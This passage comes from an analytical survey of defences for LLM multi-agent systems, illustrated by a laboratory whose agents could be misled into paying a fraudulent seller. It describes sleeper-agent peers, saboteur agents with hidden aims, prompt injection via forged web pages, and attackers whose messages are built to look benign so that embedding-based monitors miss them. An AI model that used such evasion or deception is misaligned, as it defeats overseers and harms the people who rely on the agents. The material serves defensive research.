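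Several trust-scoring systems can misjudge an agent that passes on errors or harmful instructions from another agent. Abedini and colleagues score the answer an agent gives before it reads any messages, so a gullible agent keeps its high score however often other agents mislead it later. DynaTrust checks every instruction, including those that trusted agents pass on, but when it catches a harmful one, it lowers the trust score of the sender. The sender may be an honest reviewer, so an attacker could exploit this to ruin another agent's reputation. In credibility scoring, the judge reads the whole discussion and can try to trace an error to its origin, but it has to rely on its own interpretation of the log.

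The laboratory could give every claim the lowest trust score among that claim's sources. The reviewer's recommendation would then have a trust score of 0.2, unless the reviewer had confirmed the seller independently. Ordinary code would have to record which agent read which sources, since a model's output doesn't show this. The rule is also severe, because a reviewer that reads 20 sources would pass on the score of the least trusted one, even if that source didn't influence its conclusion.

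### Agents that learn whom to trust

In all the systems above, a central program calculates the scores. An agent could instead read the other agents' past answers and decide for itself which agents to trust. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this.

In their basic experiment, one agent consulted two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. The agent saw five earlier questions with both peers' answers, then a new question with their new answers and, in some versions, their reasoning. The team trained two small models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters each, by rewarding correct final answers. With the peers' reasoning available, the trained models answered 84–87% of maths and programming questions correctly.

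Two further tests showed that the models had learned almost nothing about their peers. When the usually reliable peer was wrong and the unreliable one was right, accuracy stayed between 81% and 89%. A model that relied on the peers' track records would have followed the reliable peer and answered incorrectly. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell to 20–49%, and to 5–14% if the model saw only their answers without the reasoning. The models were choosing the more convincing of the two answers and had trouble rejecting both.

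Epistemic Context Learning judges peers and answers the question in separate stages. The model first writes a short profile of each peer's reliability, using only the past rounds. It then receives the new question and the peers' answers, with the profile in place of the past rounds. Even without training, this raised accuracy by 7–11 percentage points when the model saw the peers' reasoning. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 37 maths questions and 74 programming questions, so some of these gains amount to four or five questions. Zhou and colleagues then added a reward for identifying the reliable peer. They report that a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way beat a 30-billion-parameter model that had no access to the past rounds, and that leading models came close to 100%. If one peer is always right, an agent can reach 100% by copying it, so these scores measure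 how well the agent recognises a reliable peer, not how well it reasons.

The test with reversed peers also simulates a sleeper agent, since a peer with a perfect record suddenly gives a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues treat the stable accuracy in that test as a defect because it shows that the models ignored the record. But ignoring the record also protected the models from the peer's wrong answer. An agent that has learned to trust the record should do worse in this case, unless it also keeps checking whether each answer makes sense.

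## Detecting a compromised agent from its messages

A sleeper agent has a good record until it first lies, so its record can't expose that lie. Detectors therefore look for signs of compromise in an agent's current messages. They can measure how a language model processes a message, compare the message with those from the rest of the group, or question the agent.

### Attention as evidence

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) derives six dimensions of trustworthiness from research on human conversation: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, absence of bias, clarity and language quality. Its method, A-Trust, estimates how likely a message is to fail on each.

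The evidence comes from attention weights inside a language model. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, components called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens, setting how much each one influences the model's next step. He and colleagues found that untrustworthy messages tended to receive higher weights than benign ones, and that some heads stood out for particular faults, such as head 2 for irrelevant messages and head 21 for unclear ones in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

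A-Trust and the trust management system built around it work in five steps:

1. **Read.** A monitoring program gives the message to a language model, together with what the recipient would have in front of it: a role description, the task and the earlier messages.
2. **Measure.** For each attention head, the program takes the weights α₁ to αₙ that the last token gives to the n tokens of the message and computes their geometric mean, (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)^(1/n). It then averages each head's values over all the model's layers. Llama has 32 heads per layer, so every message becomes a list of 32 numbers.
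3. **Score.** Six small classifiers, one for each dimension, turn the list into six probabilities of a violation.
4. **Filter.** If any probability exceeds its threshold, the system blocks the message. If the factual score is in an uncertain middle range, a second model with access to web search checks the claim.
5. **Record.** The system stores the verdicts for each agent. If it has flagged more than 80% of an agent's messages over the last 20 questions, it removes the agent.

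The classifiers learned from more than 20,000 messages, in which each untrustworthy message failed on exactly one dimension. Some faults are blatant, such as a reply to a sum about apples that describes honey in Egyptian tombs. The classifiers may also rely partly on message length. Some of the false examples are single short sentences, such as a claim that Kim Jong-il is alive, and each token in a short message tends to get a larger share of attention because the attention weights from any one token add up to 1.

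A-Trust needs a model whose attention weights the operator can read, which in practice means one the operator runs itself. This model can be separate from the one that receives the message. In experiments where the agents ran on GPT-4o, a separate copy of Llama processed their messages and still caught 79–89% of the malicious ones. But the operator has to see every message and its context, which an outside company may not allow. Each check took about 0.4 seconds, compared with almost 12 for asking a language model to rate the message on the six dimensions.

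### A-Trust's results

Across four sets of questions and three communication graphs, A-Trust caught 77–90% of malicious messages, while asking a language model for ratings caught 50–68%. When there was no attack, A-Trust still flagged 7–10% of messages, counting only questions that the group answered correctly. The groups got 29–48% of the questions wrong, also without an attack, and a benign mistake can look like a violation, so the true false alarm rate is probably higher.

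The table shows the results for physics questions in a complete graph of four agents. One attack tried to make the group refuse the task, and three others tried to make it answer wrongly.

| Measure | One of four malicious | Three of four malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages caught | 81–88% | 76–84% |
| Tasks refused, no defence → A-Trust | 95% → 24% | 97% → 28% |
| Wrong answers, no defence → A-Trust | 64–75% → 47–49% | 70–77% → 49–54% |

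The group got 40% of these questions wrong without an attack, so A-Trust removed most of the damage from one attacker. With three attackers, the undefended group did about as badly as guessing among four options, and A-Trust still brought errors down to about half. Like credibility scoring, A-Trust relies on an outside judge, so it doesn't need an honest majority. He et al. write that refusals stayed below 25% even with three attackers, but their results give 28.4%. They also report that accuracy fell by less than 2% without an attack, although it fell by 4 points on programming problems.

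A fraudulent recommendation in the laboratory would be harder to catch than these attacks. It can be relevant, clear, consistent and well written, and fail only on factual accuracy, where A-Trust is weakest. At the chosen threshold, the factual classifier flagged 33% of messages that contained no factual violation, compared with 2–10% for the other five classifiers. The web search that settles doubtful cases might also lead to the fraudulent seller's own page.

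The rule for removing agents caught every malicious agent and no benign one, and it cut refusals to 1–3%, but these attackers were malicious all the time. If the system catches 85% of an agent's lies and wrongly flags 8% of its honest messages, the agent has to lie in about 94% of its messages before its average exceeds the 80% limit. An agent that lies half the time stays below 50%. He and colleagues argue that the records would expose even short bursts of malicious activity, but this is inconsistent with their own threshold. They didn't test an adaptive attacker, arguing that it couldn't see the trust scores, but an attacker could build its own copy of the system from the published code and data.

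### Detection on the communication graph

Another approach also takes into account who wrote to whom. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, use a graph neural network, a model that learns from points and the links between them. After every round of discussion, G-Safeguard turns what each agent i has said so far into an embedding h_i, and the messages from agent j to agent i into an embedding e_ji. The network then updates each agent's embedding several times:

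new h_i = COMB(h_i, AGGR{ψ(h_j, e_ji)}), over all agents j that write to i.

Here ψ combines a sender's embedding with the embedding of its messages, AGGR pools the results from all senders, and COMB merges the pooled result with the agent's own embedding. A classifier turns the final h_i into a probability that agent i is compromised. The system cuts a flagged agent's outgoing links, so the agent can still read messages but can't send any.

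The graph's links add information that a single message lacks. If the researcher and the reviewer both recommend the fraudulent seller, their recommendations may look equally suspicious, but the graph also includes the message in which the researcher persuaded the reviewer.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on conversations between GPT-4o mini agents in which they had labelled the attackers. They measured the share of agents that gave wrong or harmful answers. When DeepSeek-V3 agents connected in a star discussed common-sense questions, that share rose from 25% to 74% in three rounds without a defence, but only to 29% with G-Safeguard. A network trained on groups of eight agents also worked in much larger groups. Among 65 agents, the share after three rounds was 51% without a defence and 12% with G-Safeguard.

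G-Safeguard had mixed results against attacks through tools. With GPT-4o mini in a chain, it kept the share of harmful agents at 3%, compared with 37% without it. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share was 3–8 percentage points higher with the defence than without it in all four kinds of graph. Wang and colleagues point out that G-Safeguard can only limit an attack's spread, because an attacker has to send a message before it can be detected. In the laboratory, a single message to the payment agent may do the harm before the attacker is detected.

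The need for labelled attacks is another weakness, since a new kind of attack may look nothing like the old ones. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, train their detector only on normal conversations. For each agent, it combines three embeddings: the agent's own message, the average of its neighbours' messages and the average of the whole group's. To create examples of attackers, the program shifts some normal embeddings x in a random direction:

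x̃ = x + α‖x‖ · ε/‖ε‖.

The random vector ε sets the direction, and α sets the size of the shift as a share of the embedding's length. The detector learns to place normal agents close together and shifted ones further away. In use, it flags the agents with the lowest average similarity to the group and cuts their links. Miao and colleagues report that it generalizes to unfamiliar attacks better than detectors trained on labelled attacks.

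Flagging the least typical agent has the same weakness as selecting the most typical answer, as SecMAS does. If three of five researchers send the same false recommendation, the two honest ones are the outliers. An honest researcher could also lose its links if it alone spots the fraud.

### When malicious messages resemble benign ones

An embedding-based detector can work only if malicious and benign messages have different embeddings. Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) argue in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* that earlier tests made detection too easy because the attackers wrote in a conspicuously different style.

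They also prove that a clear separation in training can leave a gap for later attackers. Suppose a detector accepts every message with a score of at least 0, and every benign message scores at least γ. If the score changes by at most L for each unit of distance between embeddings, the detector accepts every message within a distance of γ/L of a benign one. With γ = 2 and L = 4, for example, that distance is 0.5. Training against obvious attackers can produce a large γ, because the detector can separate their messages from benign ones without a boundary close to the benign messages.

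The theorem doesn't show that a message inside this region can do harm, so Zhang and colleagues tested attackers whose messages were hard to distinguish by their embeddings. The table gives the accuracy of groups running on Llama 3.1 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. GUARDIAN is a detector similar to G-Safeguard that also tracks how the discussion changes from round to round.

| Defence | No attack | Obvious attack | Attacks resembling benign messages (average) |
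|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 21% | 39% |
| G-Safeguard | 68% | 42% | 39% |
| GUARDIAN | 67% | 34% | 33% |
| Confidence | 68% | 62% | 53% |

G-Safeguard doubled accuracy under the obvious attack. Under the less conspicuous attacks, it made almost no difference on average, and GUARDIAN reduced accuracy. The detectors still had some use, because the obvious attack did far more damage than the others without a defence. An attacker who chose the most harmful attack would have reduced accuracy to 21% without a defence and to 30% with G-Safeguard. On school maths problems, G-Safeguard also raised accuracy under the less conspicuous attacks by 3–9 points, depending on the model.

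The last row of the table is the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, which uses the sender's uncertainty instead of the meaning of its text. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability p(v) to every possible token v. The entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

is 0 if the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more options. A program averages the highest entropies in the message and converts the result into a confidence score. It then either blocks messages with low confidence or attaches the score, so that recipients can discount them. Under the harder attacks, this gave the highest accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions, 6–19 points above no defence.

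Like the hidden-level probe in CP-WBFT, this score is harder to fake than stated confidence but requires trustworthy access to the model. The comparison also favoured the remedy, because the attacks targeted embeddings, not the confidence score. The compromised agents were ordinary models instructed to argue for a wrong answer, which may be why they were less certain. A researcher agent misled by a forged web page might show no such uncertainty.

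Both kinds of evidence fade as benign agents start to repeat what the attacker said. Against the harder attacks, the confidence signal fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third (guessing gives 0.5), while the embedding signal fell from 0.60 to 0.50. Blocking low-confidence messages from the start kept the confidence signal at 0.75. The evidence also faded faster in dense graphs. At the end of the discussion, the attack success rate was 48% in a fully connected graph and 16% in the sparsest random one. Designers therefore face a tradeoff, because filters such as Self-Anchored Consensus need many links to work, but having fewer links gives detectors more time.

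### Questioning a suspect

A detector can question agents it suspects. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentXposed, which uses this approach to find agents that seem cooperative but quietly disrupt the work, for example by defending a plausible but inferior solution or by wasting time. It needs only the agents' messages and public role descriptions, so it can also be used on agents that run on another company's computers.

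AgentXposed starts by having a language model rate each agent from 1 to 10 on the six traits of HEXACO, a model of human personality that includes honesty and conscientiousness. As the discussion continues, the judge updates the ratings. For trait k of agent i, the change after turn t is

Δ = |s_i,t(k) − s_i,0(k)|.

The judge starts questioning the agent if the average change across the six traits exceeds 1 point. It follows the Reid technique, a police interrogation method, and adapts each question to the agent's earlier answers. It rates the agent again after every reply, and the final verdict depends on how much the ratings have changed.

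In tests on MMLU questions, AgentXposed detected 56–78% of the agents with hidden aims, and 75–84% of the agents it flagged were in fact compromised. The best result is consistent with detecting 62 of 80 compromised agents and wrongly flagging 12 benign ones. Agents that only wasted time were the hardest to detect. Openly hostile agents and those that stated invented facts were much easier, with up to 95% detected.

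HEXACO did better than two other personality models, the Big Five and Myers-Briggs. But a judge that simply looked for sabotage might have done just as well, so the comparison doesn't show whether personality ratings are useful. The method also relies on change from the judge's first ratings, and there may be little to measure if the agent was already pursuing its hidden aim by then. Questioning is also a poor way to find an honest mistake, because a researcher agent deceived by a forged page has nothing to hide and can explain its recommendation calmly and consistently.

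Questioning may be better suited to finding backdoors before an agent joins the group. In *The Adaptive Interrogator* (Khan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a judge agent tries conversational questions and improves them over many generations to elicit responses that expose models with hidden triggers. Khan and colleagues report detection rates of up to 100% in some configurations and almost no false alarms on benign systems. A trigger that depends on one rare phrase could still escape the search.

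### When most flagged agents are benign

As with filtered messages, false alarms about agents can outnumber true ones when compromise is rare. Suppose 2 of 100 agents are compromised, and the detector catches 90% of compromised agents and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. On average, it flags 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 compromised agents and 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 benign ones. If the system isolates every flagged agent, about 73% of the isolated agents (4.9 of 6.7) are benign.

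Every team in AgentXposed's tests had a compromised member, but most real teams may have none. The share of correct accusations in those tests is therefore weak evidence of how often accusations would be correct in ordinary use.

Repeated checks isolate more benign agents if a single alarm is enough to isolate an agent. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each round and independent errors, 14% of benign agents would lose their links within three rounds and 64% within 20. A-Trust's 80% limit and DynaTrust's gradual loss of trust avoid this, but they also give more time to an agent that lies only occasionally.

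Isolating an agent only when two detectors both flag it can reduce the share of isolated agents that are benign. If both detectors have the error rates above and err independently, they jointly flag on average 1.62 compromised agents and about 0.25 benign ones, so only 13% of the isolated agents are benign. Two detectors that both compare embeddings would probably make many of the same mistakes, so combining different evidence, such as the sender's confidence and its answers to questions, is more promising.

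A system can also respond to an alarm with something milder than isolation. Xie and colleagues compared removing suspected agents with reminding them of their role and task over several turns. Removal raised accuracy by about 10 points in several tests of knowledge and arithmetic. On programming problems, it lowered accuracy in all three communication structures, while the reminders raised it by 2–4 points, perhaps because the team kept all its members. If the laboratory's only reviewer triggers an alarm, the system could hold the payment until a staff member has phoned the seller.

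## Choosing which agents to consult

A compromised researcher can't mislead the laboratory's planner if the planner never consults it. The planner chooses which agents to consult before they send any messages for detectors to examine, so it has to rely on the information it already has about each agent. Exposure-aware selection weighs an agent's usefulness against the chance that it is compromised and the harm it could then do.

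### Expected loss

Let V(S) be the expected value of consulting a set of agents S, after paying for the model calls. Let p_i be the chance that agent i is compromised and h_i the harm it would do in that case. The planner then prefers the set with the highest

V(S) − Σ p_i h_i, summed over the agents i in S.

The formula is a convenient way to compare selection methods because each method estimates or limits some part of it. Researchers have developed these methods separately and for different systems, and few would write the decision exactly this way.

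Choosing the most trusted agent can be a mistake. Suppose one agent has a trust score of 0.95 and could cause a loss of 100, while another has a score of 0.80 and could cause a loss of 5. If the planner takes 1 minus the trust score as the chance of compromise, the first agent has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5 and the second has an expected loss of 0.20 × 5 = 1. The planner should choose the less trusted agent unless the more trusted agent's advice is worth at least 4 more.

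A trust score gives only a rough estimate of the chance that an agent is compromised. If an agent scores 95%, the missing 5% includes honest mistakes, which tend to do less harm than attacks. For a sleeper agent with a perfect record, the estimated chance of compromise is far too low. The estimate also has to include indirect routes, such as messages from a hijacked research agent to the payment agent.

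The formula also determines when to stop adding agents. Consulting a second researcher is worthwhile if it saves the laboratory an average of €6 per purchase at an expected loss of €2, but consulting a third isn't if it would save only another €1.50 at the same expected loss.

Adding up each agent's expected loss works for agents that can each do harm alone, such as agents with access to the bank account. It can give the wrong answer for agents that vote, because the risk then depends on the chance that compromised agents hold a majority. Suppose each researcher has an independent 2% chance of being compromised, and a fraudulent purchase costs €1,000. Relying on one researcher carries an expected loss of €20. If three researchers vote and the honest ones agree, the attacker needs at least two of them, which has a probability of about 0.12%, so the expected loss is €1.18. Adding up three losses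 of €20 would give €60 and make the safer group look three times as dangerous as the single researcher.

### Random committees

If the laboratory has many similar agents and doesn't know which are compromised, it can choose a committee of them at random. This takes less compute than asking every agent, and an attacker that has to pick its targets in advance can't know which agents will decide.

Suppose 4 of 20 agents are compromised and the planner draws 5 at random. Of the 15,504 possible committees, 480 include exactly three compromised agents and 16 include all four. The chance of a compromised majority is therefore 496/15,504, or 3.2%.

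That may be acceptable for one purchase, but the laboratory makes many. Over 100 independent draws, the chance of at least one compromised majority is

1 − (1 − 0.032)¹⁰⁰ = 96%.

Larger committees reduce the risk quickly:

| Committee size | Compromised majority in one draw | At least one in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 96% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 52% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% |

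If the estimate of four compromised agents is right, a committee of nine is safe because four agents can't form a majority. Larger committees aren't always safer, however. Going from three members to four raises the chance that compromised agents hold at least half the seats, enough to block a decision, from 8.8% to 16.2%.

The laboratory could also draw one committee of five and keep it for all 100 purchases. Compromised agents would still control 3.2 purchases on average, but they would have a 3.2% chance of holding a majority for every purchase and a 96.8% chance of never holding one. The permanent committee is safer if a single bad decision could empty the account, unless the attacker can find out which agents are on it and compromise three of them. Drawing a new committee for each purchase makes a few bad decisions almost certain, which is easier to accept when purchases are small and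 staff can reverse them.

### Exposure over many rounds

Sometimes nobody chooses the committee, and whichever members are available make the decision. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) analyses this problem for federated learning, in which many devices train one model together without sharing their data. Only devices with a working connection take part in each round. The limit on the share of bad members that a rule such as the median can tolerate therefore applies to the devices in that round, not to the whole population.

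Let n(t) be the number of devices in round t, f(t) the number of bad ones among them, and τ the share at which the rule's guarantee ends. The round is exposed if

f(t)/n(t) ≥ τ.

If k devices take part out of N, of which f are bad, the probability that exactly i of the k are bad is

P(i) = C(f, i) × C(N − f, k − i) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With N = 20, f = 4 and k = 5, adding the probabilities for three and four bad members gives the 3.2% above. If every round has the same independent chance P of exposure, the chance of at least one exposed round in W rounds is 1 − (1 − P)^W. This approaches certainty over time for any P above zero.

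In one simulation, 15% of 200 devices were bad, and each device had a 2% chance of taking part in any round. A round was exposed if more than 33% of its participants were bad. Although the population as a whole was well within that limit, about 21% of the rounds with at least one participant were exposed. Smaller rounds were sometimes safer. A round with one device has a 15% chance of exposure, but a round with three has a 39% chance, because one bad device among three exceeds the limit.

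An attack may still fail in an exposed round, even though the guarantee no longer holds. But in a simulated training run that used the median, the error stayed at around 0.01 when an average of 3% of the devices took part in each round, compared with less than 0.001 when 30% did. Discarding rounds with fewer than eight devices removed the spikes in the error but slowed training. Saving updates until eight had arrived avoided most of the delay. Requiring at least eight devices reduces exposure but doesn't eliminate it, since by the same formula a group of exactly eight still exceeds the 33% limit about 10% of the time.

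The preprint is roughly edited and all its experiments are simulations, but the counting behind its formulas is standard probability and applies equally to language-model agents. If the laboratory has 20 agents on its list but only five answer before a deadline, the safety of the decision depends on those five. A bad decision by agents can do more harm than a bad update in model training, which later rounds can correct, because a payment to a fraudulent seller may be final.

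Compromised members can also choose when to take part, a possibility that Maric and Abbas discuss but don't simulate. If the four compromised agents are always available but only eight of the 16 benign ones are, a committee of five is drawn from 12 agents instead of 20, and the chance of a compromised majority rises from 3.2% to 15%. The planner can remove this advantage by drawing five names from the full list and waiting for those agents to answer.

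### SGTO-MAS

A random draw ignores any information the planner has about its agents. *SGTO-MAS* (Jamshidi, 2026) uses such information and treats selection as an optimisation problem. For each query, the system chooses a new subset from a pool of 20 agents on four language models: ten reasoners, four verifiers, three tool agents and three planners.

The system starts by giving the query four risk values φ between 0 and 1, for prompt injection, the spread of invented facts, tool misuse and data leaks. It then calculates a score for each agent i,

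E_i = Σ μ_j φ_j v_ij, summed over the four threats j,

where v_ij is the agent's vulnerability to threat j and μ_j is the weight of that threat. Jamshidi calls this score the agent's exposure, but it is closer to p_i, the chance of compromise, than to h_i, the harm that would follow.

The objective combines rewards and penalties:

F = α(protection) + β(trust) + γ(compatibility) + η(quality) − δ(invented facts) − ε(tool misuse) − ζ(leaks) − κ(cost) − ψK.

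K is the number of selected agents, and the Greek letters are weights that the designer sets. Protection is the average of (1 − E_i)T_i over the selected agents, where T_i is an agent's trust score. It is highest when the agents are trusted and least vulnerable to the query. Compatibility and quality come from the agents' past work. A longer version of the objective also rewards diversity and penalises strong agreement among similar agents.

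The three risk penalties are averages, so they understate some of the danger of a larger group. Two agents that each have a 10% chance of misusing a tool receive the same penalty as four such agents, but the chance that at least one agent misuses a tool is 19% with two agents and 34% with four, if they err independently. The constraints partly correct this by capping the sum of the selected agents' exposure scores. They also cap the total cost and require at least one reasoner, one verifier and one tool agent.

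To find a good set, the system uses a search method called Gorilla Troops Optimization, loosely modelled on gorillas following a leader:

1. It creates 20 candidate sets, each represented by a list of 20 numbers, one per agent.
2. It moves each candidate's numbers towards those of either a randomly chosen candidate or the best one so far.
3. It turns the numbers into yes-or-no choices and changes any set that violates a constraint.
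4. It calculates F for every set and keeps the best.

The system repeats steps 2 to 4 for 30 iterations. With 20 agents there are only about a million possible sets, so an ordinary program could check them all. This kind of search would be needed only with a much larger pool.

Jamshidi tested the system on 500 queries, half of them adversarial:

| Method | Accuracy | Calculated risk | Time per query |
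|---|---|---|---|
| SGTO-MAS | 84.2% | 0.30 | 24 s |
| All 20 agents | 84.0% | 0.39 | 36 s |
| Debate between agents | 80.3% | 0.37 | 29 s |
| Random selection | 74.5% | 0.50 | 23 s |

SGTO-MAS selected 4.04 agents on average and was as accurate as the full pool. The full pool did slightly better on the system's internal score for its answers (0.532 compared with 0.528). The extra 16 agents therefore added very little on these queries, which is a good reason not to consult them.

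The lower risk is much weaker evidence, because the risk values came from the threat category assigned to each query and the system didn't have to recognise an attack itself. The selection also penalises the same kinds of risk that the last measure adds up, so a lower value suggests that the optimiser works, but not that fewer attacks succeeded.

The adversarial queries included prompt injections and attempts to make agents ignore their safety rules, but Jamshidi reports no test in which an attacker controlled one of the 20 agents. In the robustness tests, removing agents, adding noise to the trust scores or disrupting agreement lowered the internal score by 2.5–5.3%, but none of these changes simulates a trusted agent that lies.

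The system also hardly adapted its team size to the threat. The 500 runs produced 2,021 agent outputs and never used fewer than four agents, so at least 479 runs used exactly four. Each team had only one verifier, so if an attacker controlled it, no other agent would have the job of checking its verdict.

### Where to place a guard

The laboratory has to consult its only reviewer, but it can choose where to place a guard, which is a filter that checks the messages passing through an agent. The best position depends on the communication graph.

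Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, model the spread of hostile content with taint scores from 0 (clean) to 1 (fully contaminated). The agent at which the content enters starts at 1 and all the others at 0. In each round, the model takes the average taint of the agents that write to agent i and raises it to a power a greater than 1, which weakens faint contamination:

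I_i(t) = (average of T_j(t − 1))^a.

It then adds this influence to the agent's existing taint:

T_i(t) = T_i(t − 1) + (1 − T_i(t − 1)) × I_i(t).

Suppose both of the laboratory's researchers write to the reviewer, and only the reviewer writes to the payment agent. With a = 1.4 and one hijacked researcher, the reviewer's taint is 0.38 after the first round, and the payment agent's taint is 0.63 after the third round.

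A designer could repeat this calculation for every possible entry point and guard position. A perfect guard on the first researcher keeps the payment agent clean if that researcher is hijacked, but has no effect if the second one is. A perfect guard on the reviewer works in both cases, because every route to the payment agent passes through the reviewer. If the researchers can also write to the payment agent directly, the guard on the reviewer lowers the payment agent's taint after three rounds only from 0.70 to 0.52, and a guard on the payment agent's incoming messages would be better.

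Real guards miss some attacks, and how many they miss depends partly on where they are placed. A guard at the research agent can examine the hostile web page, while a guard at the payment agent may see only a short, plausible request to pay a seller. The designer therefore has to weigh the number of attack routes a guard covers against the evidence available at that point.

In the model, an agent's taint never falls, even if the agent checks a claim and rejects it. If the discussion lasts long enough, every agent that a tainted one can reach ends up with a taint score close to 1, like an agent without stubbornness in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing positions than for estimating the chance of compromise.

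Liang and colleagues also built a prototype defence, T-Guard, which checks what agents read from outside and applies trust evaluation and access control across the graph. They tested it on one framework, Magentic-One, with agents running on GPT-4o, and report that it blocked 94.8% of attacks. This figure includes attacks that would have failed anyway, because it is 100% minus the attack success rate. T-Guard reduced the average success rate from 48% to 5%, so it stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

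The check on outside content by itself detected about 94% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless inputs, so it may have provided much of T-Guard's protection. The results don't show how much the trust evaluation across the graph added.

### The cost of distrust

A planner could reduce its expected loss by consulting almost no other agents and checking everything, but both have drawbacks. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured the cost of checking in a survival game for four agents. Each agent knew the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team needed all four answers to form a password and escape. In every round, an agent could pass, pay one of its four coins to check another agent's puzzle, or submit a password. A correct password freed all surviving agents, while a wrong one killed the agent that submitted it. If no agent submitted a password, the game eliminated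 one at random.

Three of the agents ran on the same language model, and a script controlled the fourth. Chen measured trust by how much less the agents checked when they could remember a reliable partner from earlier games. With GPT-5.1, checks per game fell from 2.8 to 0.4. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they fell only from 6.2 to 5.7, a difference that could be due to chance.

An agent's score was the number of coins it had left if it escaped. In all five scenarios in which the scripted partner made mistakes, GPT-5.1 scored highest (2.6–3.3 coins) and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest (0.7–1.2). In these scenarios, 99% of the deaths among Gemini 2.5 Flash agents happened because no agent submitted a password and the agents kept checking until the game eliminated them.

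Gemini 2.5 Flash also came last, with 0.9 coins, when the partner never made a mistake, so its poor results may reflect a general weakness at the game. GPT-5.4 mini came third in that scenario despite forming only weak trust, because it had never checked much. The rules also favour agents that check little, since every check costs a coin and delay can be fatal. The experiment is good evidence that constant checking can be expensive, but weaker evidence that the ability to form trust makes a team successful.

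The scripted partner gave wrong answers on a fixed schedule, rather than timing them to do the most damage as an attacker might. The spacing of its mistakes still affected how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked it. After two wrong answers in consecutive games, Claude directed 57% of its checks at the partner. When the two mistakes were further apart, the share was 24%, the same as for a partner that had never been wrong. A compromised agent that spaced out its lies might therefore draw little suspicion.

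In terms of expected loss, a check that catches every bad answer is worth making if the chance of a bad answer times the harm it would do exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose a phone call to a seller costs €5 in staff time and 2% of recommendations are fraudulent. The call isn't worthwhile for a €100 order, where the expected loss is €2, but it is for a €12,000 freezer, where the expected loss is €240.

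Excluding agents has a different drawback, because the group loses their work. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a simulated fleet of self-driving taxis in San Francisco. Compromised taxis reported false positions to attract passengers and then didn't pick them up. A fleet of 35 honest taxis could normally keep up with demand, but adding one compromised taxi made the backlog and cancellations keep growing.

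The defence combined signs that a taxi's reported position was false with the taxi's record of completed and missed pickups. If either gave strong evidence of an attack, the system permanently removed the taxi. If the evidence was unclear, the taxi stayed in service while the system collected more.

Removing the compromised taxis usually stopped the decline but did not undo the damage done before they were detected. This was a particular problem for a planner that simulated future demand before assigning taxis, because its plans included pickups that undetected compromised taxis would never make. When the planner simulated only ten minutes ahead, cancellations could keep rising even after the compromised taxis were removed.

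Francos and colleagues warn that wrongly removing honest taxis would reduce the fleet's capacity, but they didn't measure the effect because their system made few or no such mistakes. The danger is greatest for a fleet with no spare capacity. The smallest honest fleet they treated as stable had 35 taxis, so wrongly removing one of them might leave too few to meet demand.

Spare capacity makes it easier to recover from an attack. With 49 honest taxis, one compromised taxi and a 30-minute lookahead, the planner that simulated demand had a smaller backlog and fewer cancellations than a simpler planner. It often lacked this advantage with only 35 honest taxis. Spare taxis should also reduce the harm from removing a taxi by mistake. Francos and colleagues suggest milder responses, such as giving a suspected taxi fewer jobs or letting it return once new evidence clears it. The laboratory could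 likewise give a suspected researcher only small orders, which would limit possible losses while still providing evidence about its behaviour.

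## Limiting what a trusted agent can see and do

Many trust systems restrict suspected agents and also give an agent more access as its score rises. Suppose the laboratory's payment agent can spend €1,000 per purchase at first and €50,000 once it has a good record. If compromised, it could do fifty times as much harm with the higher limit. By the expected-loss rule for choosing agents, the higher limit is as safe as the old one only if the chance of compromise has fallen to a fiftieth of what it was. A good record can't show that the chance has fallen that far, because a sleeper agent also has a good record.

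### The trust paradox

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) measured how trust changes what an agent reveals. In each test, one agent (the custodian) held sensitive information, such as the code to a warehouse, and another (the seeker) tried to get information or access from it. The team wrote 19 scenarios set in a company, on a deep-sea expedition and in a Mars colony, and recorded 1,488 conversations at trust levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

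The over-exposure rate (OER) is the share of conversations in which the custodian's final output goes beyond the minimum the task requires. A project manager who is planning a budget needs the team's total payroll, for example, so a list of salaries by name would count as over-exposure. Authorization drift (AD) is the variance of this rate across the three trust levels:

AD = ⅓ Σ (OER(τ) − mean OER)², summed over τ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

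| Model and framework | OER at 0.1 | OER at 0.5 | OER at 0.9 | AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, AgentScope | 5% | 34% | 41% | 0.0243 |
| Qwen, AgentScope | 13% | 37% | 56% | 0.0310 |
| Llama 3 8B, AgentScope | 5% | 22% | 71% | 0.0783 |
| DeepSeek, AgentScope | 12% | 42% | 50% | 0.0268 |
| DeepSeek, AutoGen | 38% | 55% | 56% | 0.0068 |
| DeepSeek, LangGraph | 26% | 46% | 47% | 0.0093 |

The last drift value follows from the rates in its row. The paper gives 0.0296 instead and concludes that LangGraph reacts most strongly to trust, but its own pooled rates don't support that conclusion.

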